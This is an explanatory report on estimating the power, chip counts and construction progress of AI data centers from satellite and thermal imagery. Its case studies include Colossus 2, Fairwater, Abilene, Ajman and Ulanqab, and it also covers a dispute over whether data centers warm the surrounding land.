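The power equipment at Abilene was a less reliable guide. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that the site's 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each, they would need 294 MW at peak. Gas turbines on the site could make up the difference, but an estimate based on the substation alone would have been about a third too low.

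Abilene is also unusually well documented. Epoch AI had an environmental report from the developer, an air permit application with blueprints, and a contractor's description of the substations. For an undeclared data center, analysts would probably have only the equipment visible in the image.

### Misread and missing cooling equipment

The largest known error in Epoch AI's method came from misidentifying the cooling equipment, which is the first step. Its staff mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 GW for one building.

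Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, that cool large metal fins along the outside of the building. These fans are wider than those on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, but the system removes much less heat for the same amount of air. Fairwater's fans only blow air past water in a sealed loop, while a cooling tower also evaporates water.

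Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates the site's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the first result. It bases this estimate on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips. Epoch AI lists the cooling model among its sources for Omaha and Abilene, but not for Fairwater.

Forecasts for the site are uncertain too. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected a total of 3.3 GW by late 2027 but warned that this estimate was more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW in total at Epoch AI's default PUE for hyperscalers.

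Epoch AI noticed the original error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. It might have missed a misidentification that raised the estimate by only 50%.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, so Epoch AI treats them as outside the scope of its cooling model and relies on other evidence. One option is an air quality permit, which lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. However, the largest AI data centers increasingly have too few generators to cover their peak power, so adding up generator capacity can give too low a figure.

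### The dispute over Colossus 2

Elon Musk said that xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, was running at 1 GW, and the company advertised it as having 550,000 Blackwell chips. On January 19, 2026, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but lacked the cooling for that many chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". It expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the visible cooling at 350 MW. 3DTested's republished copy of the article includes Epoch AI's statement.

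SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimated their cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. An image from January 13, 2026, six days before Epoch AI's statement, showed a large new array of air-cooled condensers that was almost complete and two more that appeared to be under construction.

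SpaceX later described the site in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing listed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, the same number SemiAnalysis had estimated from the chillers, with about 210 MW of "compute power". A second cluster had 110,000 newer GB300 processors and 220 MW. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 MW.

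Epoch AI believes that the first cluster was running by October 2025 and the second by April 2026. If so, the site had about a fifth of the advertised 550,000 chips in operation when Musk made the claim. Even with the next phase, the filing's minimum figures add up to only 440,000. The cooling evidence ruled out running 550,000 chips at full power, but more chips could already have been in the building, switched off or running slowly.

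Images from the following months showed the missing equipment arriving. By April 6 the first condenser array was operating, the second was about half finished, and workers had added more chillers. Epoch AI estimates that IT power rose from 239 MW in January to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June. Including cooling and other uses, the site's total power would have passed 1 GW between April and June, which fits the forecast that it would do so in May. But in November 2025, Epoch AI had expected this in February.

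These power figures come mostly from the filing. Epoch AI assumes that "compute power" means the power of the AI servers, so it multiplies 210 MW by an IT overhead of 1.14 to get 239 MW. With the same overhead, adding the second cluster's 220 MW brings the total to 490 MW, and adding the next phase's 400 MW brings it to 946 MW. If SpaceX meant the power of all the IT equipment, these estimates are 14% too high. Epoch AI used the images to help decide when each phase was ready and whether the filing was plausible. In June, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, and the generating equipment suggested about 900 MW.

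A newer edition of Epoch AI's list changes the estimate again, giving Colossus 2 an IT power of 1,246 MW and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. With this revision, Colossus 2 overtakes Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest known AI data center by power.

### The objection of Heim and Pilz

Heim and Pilz raised doubts in 2024 about the number of chips at a site, their type and their power use. Epoch AI's later work partly addresses the doubt about power. Its cooling model usually gives the right order of magnitude, and at Colossus 2 it showed that a claim was far too high. But the model estimates capacity, the most that the equipment is built to support. Heim and Pilz's concern about consumption remains, because the average data center on Epoch AI's list uses only 60–80% of its capacity. An individual site could use much less, for example if the building is finished and every chiller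 is in place but the chips haven't arrived.

Evidence of use has to come from other sources, such as heat. In August 2026, SynMax, a company that tracks energy infrastructure, flew a thermal camera over Fairwater (SynMax, 2026). Microsoft had declared its first facility there fully operational in June, but an industry database still listed both of the facility's halls as under construction.

The number of AI chips is harder to estimate than the power, because the calculation assumes that AI servers use nearly all the power. Some sites also run ordinary servers. At Fairwater, about 10% of capacity is for older or general-purpose machines, according to Data Center Frontier. A larger share would make the estimate less accurate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI. They accept that cooling for AI chips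 might look different from cooling for other servers, but expect that a government could hide the difference fairly easily.

The Federation also suggests estimating the number of chips by counting rows of racks. Images of a data hall's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show where the rows will go. The study does not try this at either of its two sites. The method would also need a sharp, cloud-free image from the right weeks of construction.

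Heim and Pilz's objection about chip type remains strong. Epoch AI infers the chips from the owner's purchases, which it can do for Google or Microsoft. But at an undeclared site, the analyst may not know who the owner is or what chips the owner has bought or smuggled. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, an analyst who assumed chips two years too new would overestimate computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6. This error is larger than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects for most of its power estimates, and the two can compound.

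An inspector could still calculate an upper limit on computing capacity by assuming that the site holds the most efficient chips available and runs them at full power. This limit would hold only if all the cooling equipment were visible and correctly identified. Amazon's buildings do not meet this condition, even though Amazon does not appear to be trying to hide them.

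## Tracking construction through repeated images

A finished data center's roof hides most of what analysts want to see. During construction, the site changes visibly every few weeks, and the dates of those changes help analysts judge when the data center will open and whether the owner's announcements are true.

### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding (the outer walls), installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and bring it into use. Most of these stages change what is visible from above, but commissioning happens largely indoors.

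Dated images give a rough idea of how long each stage of construction lasts. At a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, builders began clearing land on September 27, 2025. By January 4, 2026, 14 weeks later, they had mostly finished clearing and had started small sections of foundation. By March 23, another 11 weeks later, steel framing and roofing were under way on the first building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

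Cooling equipment takes longer to install. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the third building had some of its chillers in September 2025 and appeared to have all its cooling and power equipment by mid-January 2026. Once this equipment is in place, the outside changes little while workers install racks and cables. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

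An image can show the floor, and perhaps the planned rows of racks, only in the weeks before the roof closes. Analysts need a sharp image from that period, which they can easily arrange to buy if they already follow the site. If they find the building a year later, they can only hope that a satellite company happened to photograph it during those weeks.

### The Ajman data center

Images with known dates can be used to check a company's announcements, as in the case of Khazna's data center in Ajman. The Federation followed the site from May 2024 to November 2025, using free Sentinel-2 images and sharper ones from Google Earth.

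| Date | Khazna's announcements | What the image showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and white storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| October 15, 2024 | Construction has started; opening by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| November 16, 2024 | | The dark line was the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground to the east |
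| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, on top of a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Metal frame nearly complete, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

In the May 2024 image, nothing in the two yards would have shown someone searching for data centers what Khazna was about to build. A housing development was under construction just to the east.

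Khazna's first announcement was accurate about the start of work. Sentinel-2 had recorded disturbed ground the day before, and MEED (2024), a business news service, reported that the contractor Laing O'Rourke had begun construction. The schedule was much less reliable. Khazna promised to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025, according to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, while MEED reported that construction would take 15 months, until January 2026. In mid-November 2025, builders were still working on the roof.

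The claim about the steel is harder to excuse. Gulf Construction printed Khazna's statement that the steel structures were "now complete", and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated it. The nearest image was taken 18 days before the statement, and builders working very fast could have finished the steel in that time, but later images show that they didn't. If Khazna meant the metal frame visible in August, the announcement was at least four months early.

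The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as beams already made but not yet put up. The Federation also suggests that the press release was optimistic, or timed to make the project look further along than it was. Images can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that the release would have given readers the wrong idea of the site.

The same release moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. Even if the roof had been finished on the day of the November image, Epoch AI's 150-day rule would put the opening in mid-April 2026 at the earliest. The Federation says it usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to commissioning, which would be April 2026 to April 2027 if counted from October 2024.

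Official certificates can also give a misleading impression of progress. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, later gave Ajman a Tier III award, but Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE* reports that the award covered the design documents. A company can earn that award before the building is finished.

### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

Analysts have fewer sources to check the images against at VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. For Abilene, Epoch AI could draw on company disclosures, regulatory filings and drone images. Its timeline for Ulanqab relies on satellite images, the cooling model and what it knows about the supply and efficiency of chips. VNET has said the campus is meant for large language models and handles requests related to training, but it has not confirmed when each building opened.

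Builders began clearing the eastern part in late March 2024. Epoch AI judged that the first building was structurally complete in April 2025, added three months for installing the computers, and dated the start of operation to July 1. It applied the same rule to two buildings completed in August and one in September. By this method, four buildings were operating by December 2025, with 221 MW of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents.

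The three months are an assumption. Epoch AI reports no turning fans or vapour in its timeline for Ulanqab, though these signs helped it date the opening of buildings at Huawei's campus in Hohhot. Hohhot is a rough check on the three-month rule. Epoch AI described Huawei's first building there as structurally complete on February 24, 2025, and saw its fans moving on June 11, three and a half months later. Another building lacked only several cooling towers on that February date, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026, more than 14 months later. Three months looks like a reasonable minimum, and missing equipment can add a year.

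Epoch AI forecast the next opening at Ulanqab by comparing unfinished buildings with earlier ones. On May 6, 2026, building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only a roof. If it kept pace with the earlier buildings, it would be running by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings in the main section to be running by late 2027 or early 2028, with 700 MW of IT power.

That longer forecast is less reliable. By Epoch AI's own dates, the first eastern building took 15 months from clearing to operation and the second took 19, although Epoch AI writes that the eastern buildings took roughly a year each. Builders cleared the western part in late 2024 and had not finished any building there by mid-2026. It is also unclear why building 3 was not among the four buildings that Epoch AI counted as operational in March 2026, since its final roof was going on in August 2025, at the same time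 as building 4's.

The images leave little doubt about how many buildings there are or roughly when builders finished each shell, but power is less certain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If this one is, the true figure is between about 158 and 309 MW. The number of H100-equivalents also depends on Epoch AI's guess that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the likely user but marks this "speculative".

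### When a finished building starts running

Even at a well-documented American site, analysts can mistake a finished building for a working one. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated from a March 24 image that four of the eight buildings at Abilene were operational. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running there, about enough for two buildings.

In its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected its estimated opening dates from April 1 to late May for the third and fourth buildings, and from July to November for the last two. The third and fourth had looked complete in March, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI would have had little reason to change its estimates without Oracle's post, and an undeclared site would have no such post.

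### From land clearing to 1 GW

In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total facility power. None of the sites had yet reached 1 GW, so these figures were largely forecasts rather than observed build times. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW in 2026, and these forecasts can be checked against its later records. Where those records give only IT power, the table multiplies it by 1.2, Epoch AI's default PUE for hyperscalers, to estimate total facility power.

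| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date reached | Time since clearing began |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 1.1–1.3 years |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached; about 760 MW | |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached; about 810 MW | |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 2.4 years |

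The three sites that reached that point were two to four months late. The Abilene date is an estimate, because Oracle had delivered only six buildings by September and gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses a rule of thumb for some buildings, so the true dates could differ by a few months.

The other two sites fell short partly because Epoch AI revised its estimates of their size. It stopped counting five existing data centers and one tent at Prometheus after an industry expert told its staff that they were not part of the AI project. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists 636 MW of IT power, with no projected increase. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. The images were clear enough in both cases, but it was hard to decide which buildings to count.

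For newer projects, Epoch AI uses a median of 2 to 2.5 years from clearing land to reaching 1 GW. It calls this figure unproven, and at Milam it chose a completion date about a year later than the median implied because delays are more common than early finishes. The trade magazine article *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives a similar pace for ordinary construction, with the shell alone taking 18 to 24 months in most US markets.

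Some builders are much faster. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings at Abilene went from the start of vertical construction to an announced opening in 12 months, with crews working around the clock. Meta cleared land for one of its tent projects on April 27, 2025, and had the first structures up eight weeks later, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). SynMax checked 138 American projects each week by satellite and found the median build time had fallen by five months.

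Nearly 600 projects with more than 30 GW of capacity had been announced as opening in 2026, but SynMax expected only about 200, with around 10 GW, to open that year. SynMax sells its forecasts and gives few details of how it made this one. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that announcements are a poor guide to what builders are working on.

### How many clear images a two-year build allows

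A two-year build gives a satellite many chances to photograph the site. The number of usable images is roughly:

Usable images = (days of construction ÷ revisit time in days) × (1 − share of passes with cloud)

Sentinel-2 passes over a given point on the equator every five days, or 146 times in two years. If clouds spoil 60% of those passes, 58 usable images remain, or one every 12 or 13 days on average. Epoch AI's sites are mostly American and at higher latitudes, so it gets a free image of them about every three days, weather permitting.

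| Share of passes with cloud | Usable images, five-day revisit | Usable images, three-day revisit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 102 | 170 |
| 60% | 58 | 97 |
| 80% | 29 | 49 |

Short stages would also show up. With a five-day revisit and 60% cloud cover, the 14 weeks of clearing at Milam would yield about eight usable images, and the 11 weeks of foundation work about six. These are averages, though, and cloudy days tend to cluster. A three-month rainy season covers 18 passes, and if nearly all of them are cloudy, an analyst could miss the foundation work.

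The real number of images can be higher or lower. ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign* keeps a third satellite working until the end of 2026, which adds images in some places. Gascon (2025), in *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2*, lists a ten-day schedule as well as the five-day one, and a site on the ten-day schedule would get half as many images.

Radar can fill the gaps that clouds leave. Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* that each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its path every 12 days, and a pair does so every six. The mission was due to return to a six-day cycle in June 2026 after a new satellite joined it, according to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1D Data Are Available for Download at ASF DAAC* (2026). But the satellites do not record every place on every pass. In *Europe’s Copernicus Radar Constellation Reaches Full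 Strength With Sentinel-1D Activation* (2026), Exterra JSC expects them to image most of the world's land every 12 days and priority areas such as Europe more often.

Over two years, a 12-day cycle produces about 60 radar images, and a six-day cycle about 121. The 12-day cycle would roughly double the number of usable free images at 60% cloud, from 58 to 118, and triple it at 80%, from 29 to 89. As long as the satellite keeps to its schedule, an analyst also never waits more than 12 days for a new radar image, even in a rainy season.

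Radar may also help date the steel stage, because a new frame should return a much stronger echo than the bare ground did a month earlier. But Sentinel-1's pixels are too coarse to show chillers or generators, so its images would not distinguish a data center from a warehouse with the same frame. The Federation leaves radar to future research, and neither its study nor Epoch AI's methodology reports a test of how well radar can date the stages of a data center's construction.

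Sharp optical images are much scarcer than free ones. Epoch AI's page for Abilene lists five high-resolution images, and its page for Ulanqab lists four. According to the Federation, each one costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Monthly images over a two-year build would cost at least several thousand dollars per site and possibly close to $100,000. That is affordable for a few dozen known sites, but searching a whole country would probably require software that detects changes in the free images.

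### Sites with little construction to see

A company that moves into an existing building skips most of the visible stages of construction. The first Colossus site in Memphis already had a shell, so there was no large plot to clear and the main building needed no new foundations, frame or roof. Epoch AI dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared, and estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2, just over four months later. Sentinel-2 would have taken about ten usable images in that time, assuming a five-day revisit and 60% cloud, and most of the new equipment was too small for it to resolve. An owner could choose an old factory to make construction harder to track.

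A building may also be older than the images. The first Sentinel-2 satellite launched in June 2015 and the second in March 2017, according to ESA, so a shell built in 2012 has no Sentinel-2 construction record. If a suspicious building is newer, an analyst who finds it today can search the free archive for images from the months when it went up.

After construction, the outdoor machinery is the part most likely to change. Aerial photographs of Colossus from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and the October satellite image showed 12. Images can also show that work has stopped. According to Epoch AI, this happened at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

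Repeated images can miss changes inside a building. Epoch AI saw no major changes at Colossus between February and June 2026, apart from some solar panels beside the building. During those months, Anthropic agreed to take over the site's entire computing capacity.

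## Measuring waste heat from satellites and aircraft

A thermal image might show whether a finished data center is running, and perhaps how heavily it is being used, but most of the heat leaves in a form that thermal cameras record poorly.

### Where 100 MW of heat goes

Suppose a site draws 100 MW and covers 10 hectares, or 100,000 square metres. Averaged over the site, its heat output is:

100,000,000 W ÷ 100,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²

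This is about as strong as midday sun. Hoodline's *Phoenix Data Centers Turn Desert Blocks Into Digital Hot Zones* (2026) reports a higher figure from David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, who said that concentrated operations can give off thousands of watts per square metre.

The figure falls quickly over a larger area. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 million square metres:

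100,000,000 W ÷ 314,000,000 m² ≈ 0.3 W/m²

That is about a three-thousandth of midday sunlight.

Even on the site, the heat warms the roof only slightly. If the 10 hectares lost 1,000 W/m² by radiation alone, their surface would be about 100 °C hotter than surroundings at 27 °C. Data centers instead remove the heat with fans and water. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air leaves the cooling equipment at sites near Phoenix 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. At a difference of 10 °C, removing 100 MW takes about 10 tonnes of air per second, which the wind then carries away.

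If cooling towers removed all 100 MW by evaporation, they would turn about 40 kg of water into vapour every second. The vapour holds that energy until it condenses, possibly far downwind. Heat released underwater is also hard to see from above, because the surface signal weakens with depth and as the heat disperses, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains.

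Thermal cameras work at wavelengths that pass easily through air, so they record the fan guards, coils and casings that the exhaust has warmed, but very little of the exhaust itself. If those parts cover one hectare and are 10 °C warmer than the ground, they radiate about 0.6 MW more than the same area of ground. That is less than 1% of the site's heat. To calculate the rest, an analyst would need to know how much air the fans are moving, which a thermal image does not show.

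Gas turbines are much easier to see. A turbine that converts 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity discards nearly 2 MW of heat for every megawatt it supplies, mostly through an exhaust stack at several hundred degrees. A site that makes its own power this way gives off almost three times as much heat as one that draws the same power from the grid.

### Pixel size and time of day

Each thermal pixel blends everything inside it. A rough formula for the effect is:

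Apparent warming = temperature difference × share of the pixel that is warm

The table applies this to a one-hectare block of cooling equipment that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

| Pixel width | Example | Apparent warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | HotSat-2 | About 10 °C, across some 800 pixels |
| 100 m | Landsat 8 and 9 | Up to 10 °C in one pixel, or 2.5 °C in each of four |
| 500 m | A processed NASA dataset | 0.4 °C |
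| 1 km | Sentinel-3 | 0.1 °C |

Weather and differences in soil can easily hide a signal of 0.1 or 0.4 °C. Landsat might record the equipment clearly, but only if it fits neatly inside one pixel. In an image with 3.5 m pixels, rows of warm equipment stand out from the roof, although an individual chiller may be narrower than a pixel.

Sunlight makes daytime images harder to interpret. A pale roof that reflects 60% of the midday sun absorbs about 400 W/m² less than a field that reflects 20%, a difference of 40 MW over 10 hectares. Absorbed sunlight directly heats the surface that the camera records, while the servers' heat does not. A data center with a pale roof can therefore look cooler than the field it replaced, even if it gives off 100 MW, while dark asphalt can make a site look warmer.

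Thermal images taken at night avoid direct sunlight, but concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset, so the best time to take the images is usually just before dawn. At any hour, bare metal can look colder than it is because it emits little radiation and reflects the sky.

HotSat-2 passes overhead at times only partly suited to measuring waste heat. It crosses the equator northward at noon local time, according to the World Meteorological Organization's catalogue entry (WMO, *Satellite*), so its southward crossing must come around midnight, when pavements may still be warm. The midnight pass is still preferable, partly because the satellite uses a mid-wave infrared sensor (SatVu, 2026), and daytime images at those wavelengths include a good deal of reflected sunlight.

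### The heat-island dispute

Two studies from 2026 used satellite temperature measurements to test whether data centers warm the land around them, and they reached opposite conclusions. The answer matters to people living nearby and to anyone trying to locate data centers, because if a data center warmed the land for kilometres in every direction, free thermal images might be enough to find it.

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, to reduce interference from other sources of heat, and had 6,733 data points left after removing unreliable ones. Their temperatures came from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, for 2004 to 2024. They used monthly averages on a 500 m grid, with the seasonal cycle removed, and calculated:

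Warming = temperature in one month − average temperature over the preceding months

Sites were on average 2.07 °C warmer when they opened than their five-year baseline, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The preprint reports an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km. About 343 million people live within 10 km of the sites. Marinoni and colleagues attribute the warming to the data centers.

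The second study, led by Jiawei Jing, appeared in *Environmental Research Letters* in November. Jing's team followed 12 data centers in Japan's largest hub, near Tokyo, and compared them with control sites. The study's publisher describes the results in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026).

| | Marinoni and colleagues | Jing's study |
|---|---|---|
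| Sites | Thousands worldwide | 12 near Tokyo |
| Satellite record | 2004–2024 | 13 years |
| Control sites | No | Yes |
| Day and night | Combined | Separate |
| Change at the site | 2.07 °C warmer | 1.8–2.2 °C cooler by day, negligible change at night |
| Change over a wider area | 1 °C warmer out to 4.5 km | Less than 0.3 °C warmer at night around clusters |

Jing's team attributes the daytime cooling to the roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. The night result is a better test of heat from the servers, which should be easiest to detect without sunlight. At the sites the team studied in dry and continental climates, the ground did become warmer at night, but the warming came during construction, before anyone had installed servers, and it matched the warming around ordinary developments such as warehouses.

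The preprint has a large sample but no control sites, so its before-and-after comparison can't separate the data center's effect from that of other changes in the area, such as new roads, neighbouring warehouses or an unusually warm year. Leaving out dense cities doesn't solve this, because the land around a new data center is often being developed too.

The energy balance is an even bigger problem. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 6 W/m² more for each degree it warms, so keeping a circle of 4.5 km radius 1 °C warmer would take roughly 390 MW. But according to the Uptime Institute analysis *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), most sites in the preprint's dataset are only about 10 to 20 MW. By this rough calculation, the warming would need 20 to 40 times the heat such a site gives off. A separate calculation in Jing's study finds a shortfall by a factor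 of 6 to 43.

The smallest increase at any site in the preprint was 0.3 °C, which suggests an error in the data or the processing. Weather alone can move a monthly average by a degree or more in either direction, so some of these thousands of sites should have been cooler than their baseline in their opening month.

The timing of the warming is also odd. Marinoni and colleagues describe an apparent step at the start of operations. Servers are a poor explanation for a step because, as Judge points out, operators power up a data center gradually. The average increase is also almost the same against a 12-month baseline (2.03 °C) as against a ten-year one (2.12 °C). Construction doesn't fit this well, because builders would have cleared most sites well before the last 12 months, so the shorter baseline should already include much of the warming from bare ground and concrete.

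Judge nevertheless argues that roofs and car parks could account for the whole increase. They are a more plausible cause of warmer ground than waste heat, but Jing's team didn't see this effect near Tokyo during the day. Both accounts can be right if the surfaces differ, because a white roof on former cropland can cool a place in daytime and a dark car park on former grassland can warm it.

Both critics of the preprint have possible conflicts of interest. The Uptime Institute earns money from certifying data centers. Jing, according to Harper, works for the Makuhari Development Corporation. If that company develops property, as its name suggests, it could benefit from a finding that data centers don't heat their neighbourhoods. These possible conflicts are a good reason for other groups to repeat the measurements, but they don't affect the energy argument, which anyone can check using a site's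 power and the area of a circle.

The evidence better supports Jing's conclusion that waste heat from data centers of the usual size does not warm the ground for kilometres around. But data from twelve sites in one part of Japan can't show whether the same is true of the largest new campuses. Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw about 1,240 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. Spread over a circle of 4.5 km radius, that is nearly 20 W/m², so the energy balance would allow some warming there, although wind would still carry much of the heat away.

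The results near Tokyo weaken Wasil and colleagues' case for using infrared to search for data centers, because the main change in surface temperature came from the roofs. Any large building with a pale roof would produce the same change.

### Warm air downwind

Sensors on the ground have detected waste heat in the air close to data centers. From June to October 2025, Sailor's team drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from a 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler. Several cars measured the air temperature upwind and downwind at the same time. Arizona State University reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer. The effect was detectable up to about 500 m from the perimeter.

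Measuring both sides at once removes the effect of a hot day or a warm year, but it does not fully separate the servers' heat from the heat of roofs and asphalt, which also warm the passing air. Sailor called the measurements "episodic, opportunistic", according to Hoodline, and the team plans to cover more seasons and weather conditions.

These results are compatible with the study by Jing, who accepts that air in dry climates can be up to 1 °C warmer within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents. They don't support the preprint's claim of warmer ground several kilometres away. Hu, Shehabi and colleagues used a computer model of California in *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming*. The warming in their model also weakens with distance, but the grid cells are 4 km wide, too large to resolve a plume that fades after 500 m.

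A satellite would have trouble using this plume to find a data center, because thermal cameras see through the air to the ground. Sensors on cars can detect the plume, but the drivers need access to the area and an idea of where to go.

### SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine

A sharper image can show the cooling equipment separately from the roof. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 m resolution. Like an AI data center, a bitcoin mine turns a great deal of electricity into heat in halls full of chips.

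The image shows temperature differences among the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu interprets the warm parts as active and the cool ones as dormant, which is reasonable. Transformers lose a small share of the power passing through them as heat, and they lose more under load, so a warm transformer beside a row of warm chillers is good evidence that the nearby hall is running. A slightly warm transformer is weaker evidence, because a connected transformer gives off some heat even when nobody is using the power.

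SatVu also says that such patterns show whether new phases are "ramping as expected" and how energy use shifts over time. To see either, an analyst would need several images of the same equipment, preferably taken at the same hour and in similar weather. The company doesn't compare the image with the mine's electricity records in its announcement, so readers can't tell how accurately an analyst could estimate the load.

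The label "near-real-time" is also doubtful. The announcement gives no date for the image. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and the company did not launch another until March 30, 2026 (SatVu, 2026). Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that the new satellite restored the company's ability to collect its own images. If the Rockdale image came from a SatVu satellite, it was about two years old when the company published it. The temperatures could still be right, but the image could not show which parts of the mine were active in December 2025.

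HotSat-2 makes current images possible. Its first published images, which SatVu released on May 7, 2026, showed the Hermanos Díaz refinery and energy sites at Jamnagar in India and Gorgon in Australia, but no data centers. Refineries and gas plants have flares, furnaces and other very hot equipment, so they are easier to image than a chiller that blows out air 10 °C above its surroundings.

A sharp thermal image could still improve estimates based on fan counts, because it may show how many cooling units are running. But an operator can run every chiller at half load instead of switching half of them off. All of them would then look active, and an analyst who assumed full load would estimate twice the true power.

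### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI data center concerns its power supply. xAI began operating its first Colossus site in Memphis in June 2024 and brought in gas turbines to help power it, according to the NAACP, a civil rights group that later threatened to sue the company.

In March 2025, aerial photographs obtained by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal non-profit, showed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis facility. People in Memphis had known of about 15. xAI had applied to the county health department for a permit for 15 but had not yet received it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk’s xAI powering its facility in Memphis with ‘illegal’ generators*.

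The photographs did not show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that xAI was operating only 15, a figure that HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* traces to the company. The others were supposedly in storage. In April, SELC sent up a photographer in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. The software developer Simon Willison, citing the *Guardian*, writes that the pictures showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

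This is strong evidence against the claim that only 15 were in use. The exhaust stack of a running turbine is hundreds of degrees hotter than that of one in storage, so neither sunlight nor a small camera error could explain the difference. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but for the mayor's figure to be right, 18 turbines would have had to be cooling down when the airplane passed. The pictures do not show how much power each turbine was producing, because a turbine at part load is also very hot.

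The thermal images could not establish whether xAI was breaking the law. A speaker in a webinar quoted by Willison argued that the company needed no permits for the 35 turbines because temporary sources may stay for up to 364 days. In July 2025, the health department granted a permit for 15. Thermal images from July 1 showed 24 turbines still on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The 24 may include turbines that were not running. By October 19, satellite images showed 12.

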